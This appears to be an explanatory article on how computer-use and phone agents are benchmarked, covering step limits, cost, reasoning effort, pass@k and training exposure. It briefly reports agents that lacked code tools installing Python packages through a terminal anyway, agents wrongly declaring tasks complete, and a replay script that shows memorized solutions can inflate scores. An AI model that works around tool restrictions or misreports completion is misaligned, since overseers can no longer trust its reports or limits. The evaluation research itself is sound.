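Removing an agent's code tools doesn't fully separate these skills. Epoch AI found that in some runs, models without such tools still downloaded Python packages for editing spreadsheets, presumably by typing into a terminal on the desktop.

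Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, went further and gave phone agents no view of the screen at all. The agents sent commands through Android's debugging connection and received text in return. To delete a video, a GUI agent took seven steps through the Files app, while a command-line agent listed the folder, deleted the file and listed the folder again. The command-line agents combined general coding software with commercial models, and none had special training for phones:

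| Agent | How it acts | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld, 117 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | Commands | 71.8% | 51.9% |
| mini-swe-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Commands | 70.7% | 43.6% |
| Terminus-2 with GPT-5.3 Codex | Commands | 63.2% | 36.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | GUI | 69.3% | 43.2% |
| MAI-UI-8B | GUI | 68.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | GUI | 57.8% | 13.3% |

Gu and colleagues also worked with language models to write command-line solutions for as many tasks as possible. They succeeded for 103 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks (88.8%) and 101 of the 117 tasks that MobileWorld calls "GUI-only" (86.3%). Most of the "GUI-only" tasks therefore don't require the GUI. The exceptions include drawing freehand, taking a photo and copying the text of a photographed receipt.

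This is strong evidence that a high score on either benchmark doesn't prove that an agent can use a phone's interface. It is much weaker evidence that commands work better than taps, because the GUI agents in the table are fairly small open models, while the best command-line agent used one of the leading commercial models of its time. In Zhou and colleagues' later tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 85.5% on MobileWorld and Claude Opus 5 scored 78.6%, both using the phone's interface. These scores correspond to whole numbers out of 117, so the tasks are probably the same. But both models are newer than Opus 4.7, so this comparison doesn't establish whether commands work better than taps either.

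Adding a tool can change the same model's score, and it can make a weak model perform worse. Jang and colleagues tested four models on MyPCBench with screen control only, then added a tool for running commands. GPT-5.5's share of fully completed tasks rose from 23.9% to 29.3%, and GPT-5.4 mini's barely changed. The share for the larger of two Qwen models fell from 10.3% to 7.6%, although its partial score rose. The smaller one, Qwen 3.5 9B, often mixed up the formats of the two tools, and its partial score fell from 20.2% to 7.0%.

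GPT-5.5's improvement depended on a short hint in its prompt to use commands for looking things up and the GUI for carrying out the request. In a preliminary run without the hint, its partial score was about 24 points lower than with screen control alone. It tended to find an answer with commands and stop before doing the work in the app. Claude models, which received no hint, sometimes made a similar mistake. In one task, Claude read a project tool's data through its programming interface and never opened the three projects the task required it to open.

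The command-line software also affects scores. With plain commands on AndroidWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.5% in mini-swe-agent, 67.5% in Claude Code and 58.9% in Terminus-2. When Gu and colleagues added four simple tools for handling files and databases, GPT-5.3 Codex gained 12 to 14 points, while no other model changed by more than 1.4. The tools dealt with quotation marks and other special characters, which GPT-5.3 Codex had often mishandled in its own commands.

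One command can replace many taps, so a company that wants an agent to sort files should let it use code in the test. But Tang and colleagues point out that many apps can't be controlled this way and that users can't easily watch or interrupt an agent that is running commands.

### Single models and agent frameworks

Benchmark tables often list end-to-end models separately from agent frameworks. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built one such framework in *MobileWorld*, with a planner and a grounding model. The planner, a general model, looks at the screen and describes its target in words, such as "the 'Send' button at the bottom right corner". The grounding model, the smaller UI-Ins-7B, then finds the button's position. This lets a general model operate a phone even if it is bad at locating things on the screen.

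MobileWorld also has tasks in which the agent must ask the user a question or call outside tools, such as a map service. Not every end-to-end model could do these:

| System | All 201 tasks | GUI-only | Ask the user | Outside tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 + UI-Ins-7B | 51.7% | 54.0% | 62.2% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro + UI-Ins-7B | 46.3% | 55.6% | 24.4% | 48.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 + UI-Ins-7B | 43.8% | 47.8% | 37.8% | 50.0% |
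| Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS | 20.9% | 26.3% | 32.4% | Not tested |
| UI-Venus-72B | 10.4% | 16.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 4.5% | 7.7% | Not tested | Not tested |

The first column counts untested tasks as failures. GUI-Owl-7B completed nine tasks, which the first column scores out of 201 and the GUI-only column out of 117. The first column is a fair measure of how much of MobileWorld each system can handle, but the GUI-only column is a better measure of how well the models operate apps.

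The best framework still leads the best end-to-end model by 29 points on the GUI-only tasks. But the frameworks also used much stronger general models as planners, so this lead doesn't show that splitting the work between two models is better. More recent results make it likely that the stronger planners explain the lead. GPT-6 Astra scored its 85.5% without a separate grounding model. Zhou and colleagues report 59.0% for UI-Venus-2-9B, a specialized model with only nine billion parameters, which also had no separate grounding model. Both scores are higher than those of every framework in the table.

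Tang and colleagues call frameworks a "separate regime" that isn't directly comparable with small trained models. This makes sense because they were testing a training method, which raised a two-billion-parameter model's score on the GUI-only tasks from 11.1% to 17.1%. A framework's score of 55.6% with Gemini 3 Pro is almost no help in judging whether that method works.

Someone buying an agent has no reason to separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it. If openJiuwen's harness helps a model complete ten more tasks in every hundred, the buyer still benefits. A single table of all systems is most useful to this buyer.

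Researchers who want to compare models have to decide what to hold constant. The three framework rows in the table share the same harness and grounding model, so their differences come mostly from the planners. But this design doesn't measure how well a planner can locate screen elements itself, and a shared harness may suit one model better than another, which can affect the ranking. Zhou and colleagues instead use a separate harness for each model, so that each can work with prompt and action formats suited to it. The scores then also depend on how well each harness fits its model.

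Jang and colleagues compromised by using each developer's own agent software but giving every agent the same basic tools for screen control and commands. They also gave the GPT and Qwen agents a hint, a few sentences long, that Claude didn't get. Without it, GPT-5.5 would have lost many points, although an identical prompt would have looked fairer.

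## Limits on steps, time, money and attempts

An agent that never signals it has finished could run forever, so a live benchmark needs a rule for stopping it. The usual rule is a limit on steps, and some testers add a limit on time. Testers also decide how long the model may reason before each action and how many times it may try the task. Under a stricter limit, the same agent can fail a task it would otherwise have completed slowly.

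### What counts as a step

In its simplest form, a step is one pass through the loop of screenshot, answer and action. When the count reaches the limit, the harness ends the run and the checker grades whatever state the device is in. With a limit of 15 steps, an agent that would have saved the 6:30 alarm on its sixteenth step fails.

One step can contain several actions. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for measuring agents' speed that counts each request to the computer as a step. Clicking a field, typing a name and pressing Enter is one step if the agent sends all three actions together, and three if it sends them separately. GPT-6 Astra, tested both ways on 50 OSWorld tasks, averaged 7.1 steps per task when it could combine actions and 16.5 when it couldn't. It scored 91.6% either way, because the limit was 500 steps. A limit of 15 would probably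 have lowered its score much more when it couldn't combine actions.

Steps can also be counted by the model's answers. At its highest reasoning setting, Muse Spark 1.1 averaged 26 answers, 70 requests and 146 individual actions per OSWorld task. A run of that average length would finish within a limit of 50 answers, but a limit of 50 requests or 50 actions would cut it short.

The savings from combining actions also depend on the program. For *OSWorld-Human* (2025), Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang worked out a short sequence of actions by hand for every OSWorld task, then grouped the actions that a person could perform from a single screenshot. Grouping cut the average spreadsheet task from 13.6 steps to 5.9, but the average task in the email program Thunderbird only from 9.6 to 8.8.

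Reaching the limit doesn't always end the run. When the agent in *Surfer 2* reaches 100 steps on OSWorld, the harness clears the agent's memory, leaves the computer as it is and lets the agent continue. This limit therefore allows more steps than a 100-step limit that ends the run.

### When a higher limit helps

In July 2025, XLANG Lab reported that OpenAI's o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0% on OSWorld-Verified, depending on the step limit. Although the result is dated, it shows that the step limit alone could change a model's score by a factor of about 2.5.

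Other agents gain very little from extra steps. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, ran small open models on 361 OSWorld tasks with limits of 15, 50 and 100 steps. Raising the limit barely improved success rates for most models, while the cost kept increasing. Fewer runs hit the limit, but more ended with the agent wrongly declaring success, and extra steps don't help an agent that hasn't noticed its mistake.

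Some strong models don't need the extra steps either. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) reports that, with a 100-step limit, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 148 tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on none. A different interface for controlling the computer cut Gemini's count to 93 and raised its score by 12.9 points, mostly on tasks where it had run out of steps. A higher limit alone might have produced some of this gain.

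### Plotting the score against the budget

A tester can avoid choosing a single limit by reporting the score at many limits. For a budget of b steps:

score at b = tasks completed within b steps / tasks attempted

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks. Agent A starts work immediately and rarely checks anything. Agent B first looks through the relevant files and reviews its work at the end.

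| Step limit | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 40% | 24% | A by 16 points |
| 30 | 46% | 43% | A by 3 points |
| 50 | 49% | 57% | B by 8 points |
| 100 | 50% | 66% | B by 16 points |

A scores much higher than B at 15 steps, and B scores much higher than A at 100. Both results are correct, but a single score would not show that A has almost stopped improving while B is still gaining, or that B overtakes A between 30 and 50 steps. That crossover matters to anyone deciding how long to let an agent run.

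*SceneActBench* (2026) found such changes in ranking in tests on 3D scenes with budgets of 10 to 150 steps. Scores rose by 12 to 28 points overall, but in one category changes ranged from a 3.0-point loss to a 6.1-point gain. Scores can fall because an agent that keeps working can spoil a good result.

The benchmark's developers built these curves by grading saved points from longer runs, which avoids a new run for every limit. This method assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under a shorter limit. If the harness tells the agent how many steps remain, each limit needs its own run, because the agent might hurry or skip its checks under a shorter one.

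A curve can also help distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of steps. *Gym-Anything* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash completed 2.0% of a set of very long desktop tasks with a limit of 50 steps, 2.5% with 100, 6.5% with 200, 7.5% with 500 and 11.5% with 2,000. A test that stopped at 100 steps would have suggested that extra steps hardly mattered. The score probably jumped between 100 and 200 steps because most of the tasks need at least about 100.

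Readers can still draw some conclusions from scores with different step limits, even without a curve showing how scores change with the limit. Abhyankar and colleagues list UI-TARS-1.5 at 42.5% with 100 steps and Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 at 41.4% with 50. These figures don't show which would lead with equal limits. But Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 scored 34.5% with 50 steps, while Claude 3.7 alone had scored 28% with 100. The difference in limits can't easily explain that lead, because Agent S2 had fewer steps.

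### Time

A step limit only loosely controls how long a user waits. Abhyankar and colleagues (2025) found that Agent S2's late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the harness sent the model a growing history. Model calls for planning and reviewing took up 75% to 94% of the time. An agent needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a person less than 30 seconds.

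The leading agents in the study also took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. To reflect this, Abhyankar and colleagues weight each success by its efficiency:

credit for a success = steps in the hand-made route / steps the agent took

An agent that takes 20 steps on a 10-step task gets half credit. This scoring lowers UI-TARS-1.5 from 42.5% to 23.7% and Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 from 41.4% to 28.2%, which puts Agent S2 ahead.

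Measuring time directly comes closer to what users care about, but the results are harder to reproduce because they also depend on the machine and the model provider's servers. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore run every agent on the same kind of virtual machine. Their clock starts when the agent receives the instruction and stops when it finishes or reaches a limit, so it excludes setup and grading. They allow 11 hours per task on OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, so the time limit should rarely end a run.

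They also checked whether the computer received the right clicks and keystrokes. With a common method of sending them, 11 of 94 test cases failed. In one, the agent's command was to type "<", but the computer typed ">". Having to correct such errors would make an agent look slower than it is.

To reduce the expense, the platform uses 50 of the 295 OSWorld tasks that don't depend on live internet services. Aggarwal and colleagues chose tasks that preserve the pattern of scores across agents. When they tested the method on models left out of the selection, the 50-task score differed from the full score by 2.2 points on average, so gaps of a point or two between agents mean little. These are some of the results, with partial credit included:

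| Model and reasoning effort | OSWorld score | Time per task | Cost per task | OSWorld 2.0 score | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 s | $0.53 | 68.2% | 15 min | $6.34 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.71 | 76.9% | 21 min | $8.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.11 | 35.3% | 23 min | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 91.6% | 250 s | $0.22 | 59.9% | 34 min | $2.91 |
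| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 s | $0.39 | 52.1% | 23 min | $10.01 |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 89.6% | 444 s | $0.50 | 28.5% | 80 min | $5.63 |

The fastest agents are now about as quick as people on short desktop tasks. In 2025, agents could take many minutes over simple edits. The published human time for the original OSWorld is 112 seconds per task, but that figure covers all 369 tasks, not just the short ones.

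An agent can take longer when the computer returns screenshots sooner. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from 2 or 3 seconds to a few hundredths of a second or less, GPT-6 Astra's average time at low effort rose from 89.5 to 99.0 seconds. Some screenshots arrived before the program had reacted and didn't show, for example, a "Save As" window, so the agent had to request another screenshot.

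### Money

Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort matches GPT-6 Astra's best OSWorld score in the same time for less than a sixth of the price. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, it scores less than half as much, so a buyer who looked only at the short tasks could easily choose the wrong model for long ones.

Cost per attempt can also be misleading when many attempts fail. The best configuration in the first OSWorld 2.0 tests cost about $72 per task and completed 20.6% of tasks, so each completed task cost about $350. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 leveled off at around 13% but used less than a fifth as many tokens, the pieces of text that providers charge for. It therefore used less than a third as many tokens per completed task. That could make it the better choice for someone with a fixed budget, if failed attempts do no damage.

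Testers could limit spending instead of steps, which would let each agent decide how to divide its budget between thinking and acting. But after a price cut, the same agent could take more steps within the same limit and score higher without having improved.

### Reasoning effort

Many models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. Im and colleagues tested four levels with GPT-5.1 on MobiBench:

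| Reasoning effort | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Delay per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.55% | $0.065 | 43 s |
| Low | 39.17% | $0.071 | 56 s |
| Medium | 42.13% | $0.080 | 75 s |
| High | 44.29% | $0.110 | 134 s |

The agent completed 19 more of the 508 tasks with high reasoning effort than with no reasoning, but the delay was about three times as long and the cost was 69% higher. Im and colleagues suggest that operating an interface depends more on quick visual recognition than on deliberation.

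In live tests, more reasoning per step can raise an agent's score and save time. On OSWorld, Aggarwal and colleagues found that moving Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium effort raised its score from 33.6% to 57.6% and cut the average time from 492 to 268 seconds. At low effort, the model kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. At medium effort, it needed far fewer steps. MobiBench can't measure this benefit, because one wrong action fails the task.

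The value of extra reasoning also depends on the tasks. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium effort doubled the time on OSWorld without raising the score, but added almost 25 points on OSWorld 2.0. High effort added only another 0.3 points on OSWorld 2.0 and took 49% longer than medium. A comparison between two models can therefore depend on which effort settings the tester picks. A low step limit is likely to reduce scores most for models that need many steps because they reason too little.

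### One attempt or several

A tester can give an agent one attempt at each task and report the result. The agent can also make several attempts, from which a selector, usually another model, chooses one to submit without knowing the correct answer. Lee and Choi cite Agent S3 as a system that selects among whole attempts. A third option is to have the benchmark's checker grade every attempt and count the task as completed if any attempt passes.

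Suppose that an agent tries each of 100 tasks three times. All three attempts succeed on 40 tasks, two succeed on 20, one succeeds on 20, and none succeeds on the other 20. The selector finds a successful attempt on 30 of the 40 tasks with mixed results. The same 300 attempts then give three different scores:

one attempt, on average: (40 × 3 + 20 × 2 + 20 × 1) / 300 = 60%

selector's choice: (40 + 30) / 100 = 70%

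best result: (40 + 20 + 20) / 100 = 80%

A user could run the agent once and expect about 60%, or pay for three attempts and a selector and expect about 70%. The 80% best-result score relies on the benchmark's checker to identify the successful attempt. A user would need a perfect checker for every request to reach it, and most everyday requests don't come with one. The score is still useful to researchers as an upper limit on what a better selector could achieve.

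A selector can choose among several attempts only if they run on separate copies of the computer or are easy to undo. Otherwise, three attempts at ordering lunch may result in three orders. Choosing between plans before acting avoids this problem. Lee and Choi tested such a system with small models, using a judge to pick one of several plans at each step. More plans improved the results, but the system was less accurate than a simple single-model agent and used many more tokens.

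An agent can also receive feedback within one attempt. *Gym-Anything* added an auditor that reviews the run and points out missed parts of the task, which raised Gemini 3 Flash's completion rate from 11.5% to 14.0% under the same 2,000-step limit. A user could run such an auditor too, as long as it doesn't have access to the benchmark's answers.

The scoring rule matters less for an agent that keeps passing and failing the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra's OSWorld score at low effort rose only from 90.8% to 91.6% when Aggarwal and colleagues counted the best of five attempts at each task. The label "best of three runs", which accompanies Gemini 4 Argon's OSWorld 2.0 score, could mean the highest of three overall scores or the best attempt at each task, and the difference can matter more for less consistent agents. In the example above, each full run might score about 60%, while taking the best attempt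 at each task gives 80%.

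## What the agent was trained on

An agent that has practiced a benchmark's own tasks may score well on them and still struggle with similar tasks elsewhere. Training exposure is how much an agent's training data overlaps with a benchmark's tasks, apps, screens or solutions. When two agents with the same success rate differ widely in exposure, their scores are evidence of different abilities.

### Degrees of exposure

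Suppose the test task is to set an alarm for 6:30 in a particular clock app. The agent's training could have included any of the following:

| Training | Example | What success still tests |
|---|---|---|
| No GUI training | Ordinary text and images | Whether general knowledge is enough to operate an interface |
| Other apps | Practice in email and shopping apps | Whether skills such as finding buttons carry over to a new app |
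| The same app | Starting timers in this clock app | Whether the agent can carry out a new kind of request in a familiar interface |
| The benchmark's training split | "Set an alarm for 7:15" | Often only whether the agent can adapt a known procedure to new details |
| Some of the test tasks | Many attempts at the 6:30 task itself | Whether the agent learned this task and can repeat it |
| Recorded solutions | The exact taps that set the 6:30 alarm | Only recall, if the phone always starts in the same state |

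A training split is a set of tasks reserved for practice, and what the remaining tasks measure depends on how researchers make the split. In *Generalization in Online Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Agents*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) split AndroidWorld in three ways, so that the test contained new details, new task templates or new apps. Their training beat learning from demonstrations when only the details were new, but new templates and apps remained much harder. According to *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026), the study also found that practice in the target app can improve results there, although the app is then no longer new to the agent.

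Many published tests are near the bottom of the table. *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that most evaluations of agents trained by reinforcement learning test them in the environment they were trained in, or even on the same tasks. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks many times, and training makes the actions that led to success more likely.

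The top row may contain almost none of the leading models of late 2026. Their developers sell them as computer-use agents and rarely disclose what they were trained on. Complete runs from OSWorld and several web benchmarks are also public, so a model's training data could include them unintentionally.

### Training on 128 OSWorld tasks

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, give enough detail to separate the tasks their agent practiced from those it didn't. They started with UI-TARS-DPO-7B, a small model already trained to operate interfaces, and trained it further on 128 of OSWorld's 369 tasks and 43 of AndroidWorld's 116. Training consisted of eight passes through the tasks, each with a budget of 16 attempts per task, for an average of 128 attempts per task overall. They used the benchmarks' own rules to judge which attempts succeeded.

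They compared their method, STEP, with two others, T-GRPO and GiGRPO, which practiced on the same tasks. Each method has two scores per benchmark, one on the training tasks and one on the whole benchmark, which includes those tasks. Subtracting the first group from the second gives approximate results for the tasks that the agents never practiced:

| Model | OSWorld, 128 practiced tasks | OSWorld, other 241 | AndroidWorld, 43 practiced tasks | AndroidWorld, other 73 |
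|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 53 completed | 9 completed | 29.8% | 29.6% |
| T-GRPO | 62 completed | 8 completed | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| GiGRPO | 71 completed | 7 completed | 39.2% | 30.9% |
| STEP | 80 completed | 8 completed | 47.6% | 44.6% |

STEP raised the score on the whole of OSWorld from 16.8% to 23.8%. These overall scores do not show that all of the gain came from tasks the agent had practiced. It completed 27 more of those tasks and about one fewer of the rest. All three methods improved results on the practiced tasks, and none improved results on the others.

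Chen and colleagues suggest that the OSWorld gains don't fully transfer because their 128 training tasks came from an earlier selection that favored tasks a model had some chance of completing. The other 241 tasks were therefore harder, and the original model completed only about 4% of them. This is a good explanation for at least part of the pattern, because a somewhat better agent might still fail nearly all of those harder tasks. Still, the training tasks account for 80 of the 88 successes behind the headline score.

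The AndroidWorld result is more encouraging. The researchers drew the practice tasks at random, with at least one from every app. STEP raised the agent's score by about 18 points on the practiced tasks and 15 on the others, so most of the gain carried over. T-GRPO's gain didn't carry over at all, and very little of GiGRPO's did. But because every app in the test also appeared in training, even STEP's score of 44.6% doesn't show how well the agent would do on unfamiliar apps.

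### Tables that mix trained and untrained agents

Papers on training methods often list their agent next to general models. In *Android Coach*, Gan, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on about 2,000 tasks, a mix of randomized AndroidWorld tasks and tasks they had collected for AndroidLab, another phone benchmark. Their results table lists the trained model at 41.1% on AndroidWorld and Claude Sonnet 4 at 41.0%, and the paper describes the small model as outperforming Claude.

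The two scores are nearly equal, but they measure different things. The small model's score measures how well it does after a lot of practice with AndroidWorld's kinds of request, in AndroidWorld's apps. Claude Sonnet 4's score measures how well a general model does without that practice, as far as anyone outside Anthropic knows. The first score may matter most to a company that plans to train an agent for a fixed set of jobs, while the second should matter more to someone who wants help with whatever apps are on their phone.

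*MobileRL* has the same problem on a larger scale. Its training used 2,000 AndroidWorld tasks and 1,103 AndroidLab tasks, as well as recorded demonstrations. GLM-4.1V-9B-Base, one of the open models it started from, scored 7.7% on AndroidWorld, and *MobileRL*'s final nine-billion-parameter agent scored 80.2%. AndroidWorld has only 116 templates, so the 2,000 training tasks very probably include many of the test's templates with different names, dates and amounts. The comparison table again includes general models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

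### Matched comparisons

A fairer way to measure a training method is to train copies of one model in different ways and test them all under the same protocol. Gan and colleagues do this in another part of their table. The original UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 32.8% on AndroidWorld. After equal training time, copies trained with two standard methods, PPO and GRPO, scored 37.4% and 38.2%, and the copy trained with Android Coach scored 41.1%. Because the copies had the same starting weights and the same kind of practice, the differences between their scores come mainly from the methods.

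ClawGUI-2B and MAI-UI-2B are also a matched pair. Tang and colleagues started from MAI-UI-2B's weights and trained the model further on 64 virtual phones running in parallel. After every action, a larger model judged whether the action had helped, so the agent also received feedback during long tasks. Both models then attempted the 117 GUI-only tasks in MobileWorld with a limit of 50 steps:

- MAI-UI-2B, before the extra training: 11.1%, or 13 tasks
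- the same model trained with feedback only on the final result: 14.5%, or 17 tasks
- ClawGUI-2B, with feedback on individual steps as well: 17.1%, or 20 tasks

The model's size and starting weights are the same in all three cases, so they can't explain the gains, although differences of three to seven tasks are statistically uncertain. This comparison is much more informative about the training than the paper's other claim, that ClawGUI-2B beats "larger untrained models" such as UI-Venus-72B, which scores 16.4%. UI-Venus also has GUI training, but it may lack practice in MobileWorld, where Tang and colleagues trained their agent.

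A matched comparison shows that training worked, but not what the agent learned. ClawGUI-2B was trained on MobileWorld's own virtual phones, and the paper's description of the training doesn't specify the tasks. If they included some of MobileWorld's 117 tasks, the seven extra successes could resemble STEP's gains on OSWorld; otherwise, they would be evidence of a broader skill.

### A script that never looks at the screen

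In May 2026, D'Oro and colleagues tested the most extreme kind of exposure. They ran a leading model on a benchmark and saved the actions from a successful run of each task it completed. A script of about one megabyte then replayed those clicks, taps and keystrokes in order, with no screenshots and no ability to react.

| | OSWorld | MobileWorld, 96 tasks | DigiWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 70.6% | 32.7% | 45.7% |
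| Replay script | 71.1% | 41.5% | 6.9% |

The source model was Claude Opus 4.6 on OSWorld and DigiWorld, and Gemini 3 Pro on MobileWorld. D'Oro and colleagues left out 105 of MobileWorld's 201 tasks, mostly because the researchers couldn't access the outside services the tasks needed or because those services were unstable on their machines. The MobileWorld figures therefore aren't comparable with scores on the full benchmark or on the 117 GUI-only tasks.

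The script did slightly better than its source on OSWorld and almost nine points better on MobileWorld. It failed on DigiWorld, the researchers' own benchmark, because the data, appearance and starting screen can differ from one attempt to the next. A recorded tap that hit the alarm app's plus button in one layout may hit an empty part of the screen in another.

### Why replay equals pass@k

A script that only replays a model's recorded actions can score higher than the model because it draws on several of the model's attempts. In a deterministic environment, where the same actions from the same starting state always have the same result, the script's expected score equals the model's pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds.

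Take one task, and let p be the probability that a single attempt by the source model succeeds. The argument has four steps:

1. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the k attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ.
2. At least one attempt therefore succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. This is the task's pass@k.
3. If at least one attempt succeeded, the script has a successful recording. The task starts in the same state as before and the script performs the same actions, so the result is the same and the checker passes it again.
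4. If no attempt succeeded, the script has nothing to repeat and fails. It therefore succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same value as in the second step.

Averaging over all the tasks gives the result for the whole benchmark. For example, suppose a benchmark has three tasks, on which a model succeeds with probabilities of 50%, 20% and 0%. With three attempts to record, the scores are:

model, one attempt: (50% + 20% + 0%) / 3 = 23.3%

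replay script: (87.5% + 48.8% + 0%) / 3 = 45.4%

With 20 attempts, the script would reach 66.3%, close to the two-thirds of tasks that the model can complete at all. More attempts never lower the expected score. If the model has some chance of completing each task, enough recorded attempts will bring the script's expected score arbitrarily close to 100%.

Real test machines are only approximately deterministic. A program that loads a second late can make a recorded sequence fail, which may be one reason the script gained so little on OSWorld. Another may be that the source model mostly passed and failed the same tasks each time, so extra attempts would have added few new recordings.

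### What the replay result does and doesn't prove

The experiment proves that memory alone can produce a high score on a fixed set of tasks. A score of 70% on OSWorld therefore doesn't show that an agent understands what it sees if the agent could have learned the solutions.

The script's result doesn't prove that any particular model memorized the solutions. D'Oro and colleagues gave the script recordings of them, while a model would have to learn the solutions in training and reproduce them, often as long sequences of exact positions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 70.6% on OSWorld and 45.7% on DigiWorld, but this gap isn't evidence of memorization either, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and different kinds of device.

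The researchers' claim that every score from a static environment partly reflects exposure is well supported. Their stronger conclusion, that static benchmarks largely measure whether the correct sequence "is known, not whether the agent can reason about what it sees," is too strong. An agent that doesn't already know the solution still has to find it by reading the screen, and the recordings exist only because the source model completed the tasks.

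Memorization can be tested directly by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the icons or the names in a spreadsheet, and measuring how much the score falls. STEP's agent would be worth testing this way because it made about 128 attempts at each practiced OSWorld task, always from the same initial state, and improved only on those tasks. Memorized sequences would produce that pattern, but so would ordinary learning if the remaining tasks were too hard. Running the agent on the 128 practiced tasks with different files would help distinguish the two.

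AndroidWorld's random details block plain replay, but they don't stop an agent from learning a procedure by heart and filling in the new details.

### How DigiWorld varies the task

DigiWorld has 15 Android apps that its developers built for the purpose, including a bank, an email program, a music player and a food delivery service. It has 387 task templates, such as "Send $<amount> to <recipient>", and varies four things independently:

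- the details of the request, such as sending $50 or $200
- the data in the app, for example three contacts or fifty
- the appearance, including colors, fonts, and how tightly the layout packs things together
- the starting screen, such as the home page or a settings page.

Each app has about ten sets of data, ten visual themes and ten starting states. Together with the different requests, they give more than 3.2 million combinations. The replay script completed only a few tasks, mostly simple ones such as logging out, where the button stays in the same place.

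Random combinations can easily produce broken tasks, such as a request to send $200 from an account that holds $150. DigiWorld's software excludes such impossible tasks before testing begins. It also checks that any names and records added for a task fit the rest of the app's data, and it drops any combination for which the checker reports success on the untouched starting state.

D'Oro and colleagues measured the effect of each kind of variation by comparing pairs of set-ups that differed only in that respect. For Claude, changing the visual theme shifted the success rate up or down by an average of 16 percentage points, changing the data by 17, and changing the starting screen by 14. These averages ignore the direction of each change, so chance differences between attempts also raise them. But they suggest that a test with one theme and one set of data can easily misrepresent how an agent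 handles a particular task.

DigiWorld follows five design principles that the researchers recommend for all such benchmarks, under the name PRISM:

- **Privileged verification.** The checker inspects the app's internal data wherever possible.
- **Realistic environments.** The apps look and behave like real ones.
- **Integrity-checked configurations.** Software confirms that every version of a task is possible, consistent and not already complete.
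- **Sandboxed execution.** The test depends on nothing outside its own environment and can reset exactly.
- **Multifactorial variability.** Several features, such as data and appearance, vary independently.

D'Oro and colleagues rated ten other benchmarks against these principles, and none satisfied all five. OSWorld failed on variability, because each of its 369 tasks has one fixed start and one fixed goal. The ratings are useful as a checklist, but D'Oro and colleagues developed the only benchmark that got full marks, and some of their ratings are generous. For instance, they rated OSWorld as fully sandboxed, although Epoch AI found that about 10% of its tasks depend on live internet data.

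Variation doesn't fully offset an agent's earlier exposure to the apps. An agent that trained for weeks in DigiWorld's 15 apps couldn't rely on replaying a recording, but it would still know where each app keeps its settings. Testing whether an agent can manage without that knowledge requires apps it hasn't used.

### New apps

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) introduces AnyAppBench, a benchmark that keeps the request the same and changes the app. It has 100 task templates, about half from AndroidWorld and the rest new, in ten categories such as calendars, maps and clocks. It pairs them with the 11 apps that AndroidWorld uses for these categories and with 41 new ones. For example, setting an alarm for 6 p.m. is the same task in every clock app, and a separate checker for each app looks for an active alarm at that time.

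| Agent | AndroidWorld tasks, original apps | AndroidWorld tasks, new apps | New tasks, original apps | New tasks, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI Voyager-4B | 53.9% | 28.6% | 23.2% | 19.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.4% | 25.3% | 40.0% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 52.1% | 79.0% | 58.9% |
| Average of 13 agents | 46.0% | 32.7% | 45.2% | 31.4% |

UI Voyager, a small model trained specifically for GUI tasks, beats the general model Qwen2.5-VL-72B by 15.5 points on AndroidWorld's original tasks but trails it by 16.8 points on new tasks in the same apps. The average agent does about equally well on both sets, so the new tasks aren't harder in general. This is strong evidence that UI Voyager's advantage depends on familiarity with the original tasks. Tran and colleagues say that developers tuned several of the agents on the original tasks, but that it is generally not known exactly what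 the agents saw in training.

The drop of about 13 points in new apps is harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 29 points lower on the AndroidWorld tasks when only the app changed, but just slightly lower on new tasks in the original apps. Its training may have included the original apps, but the new ones may also be harder to use. Tran and colleagues chose them for their varied interfaces and checked that a person could complete every task with the same basic actions. This shows that the tasks are possible, but not that the new apps are as easy to use as the originals.

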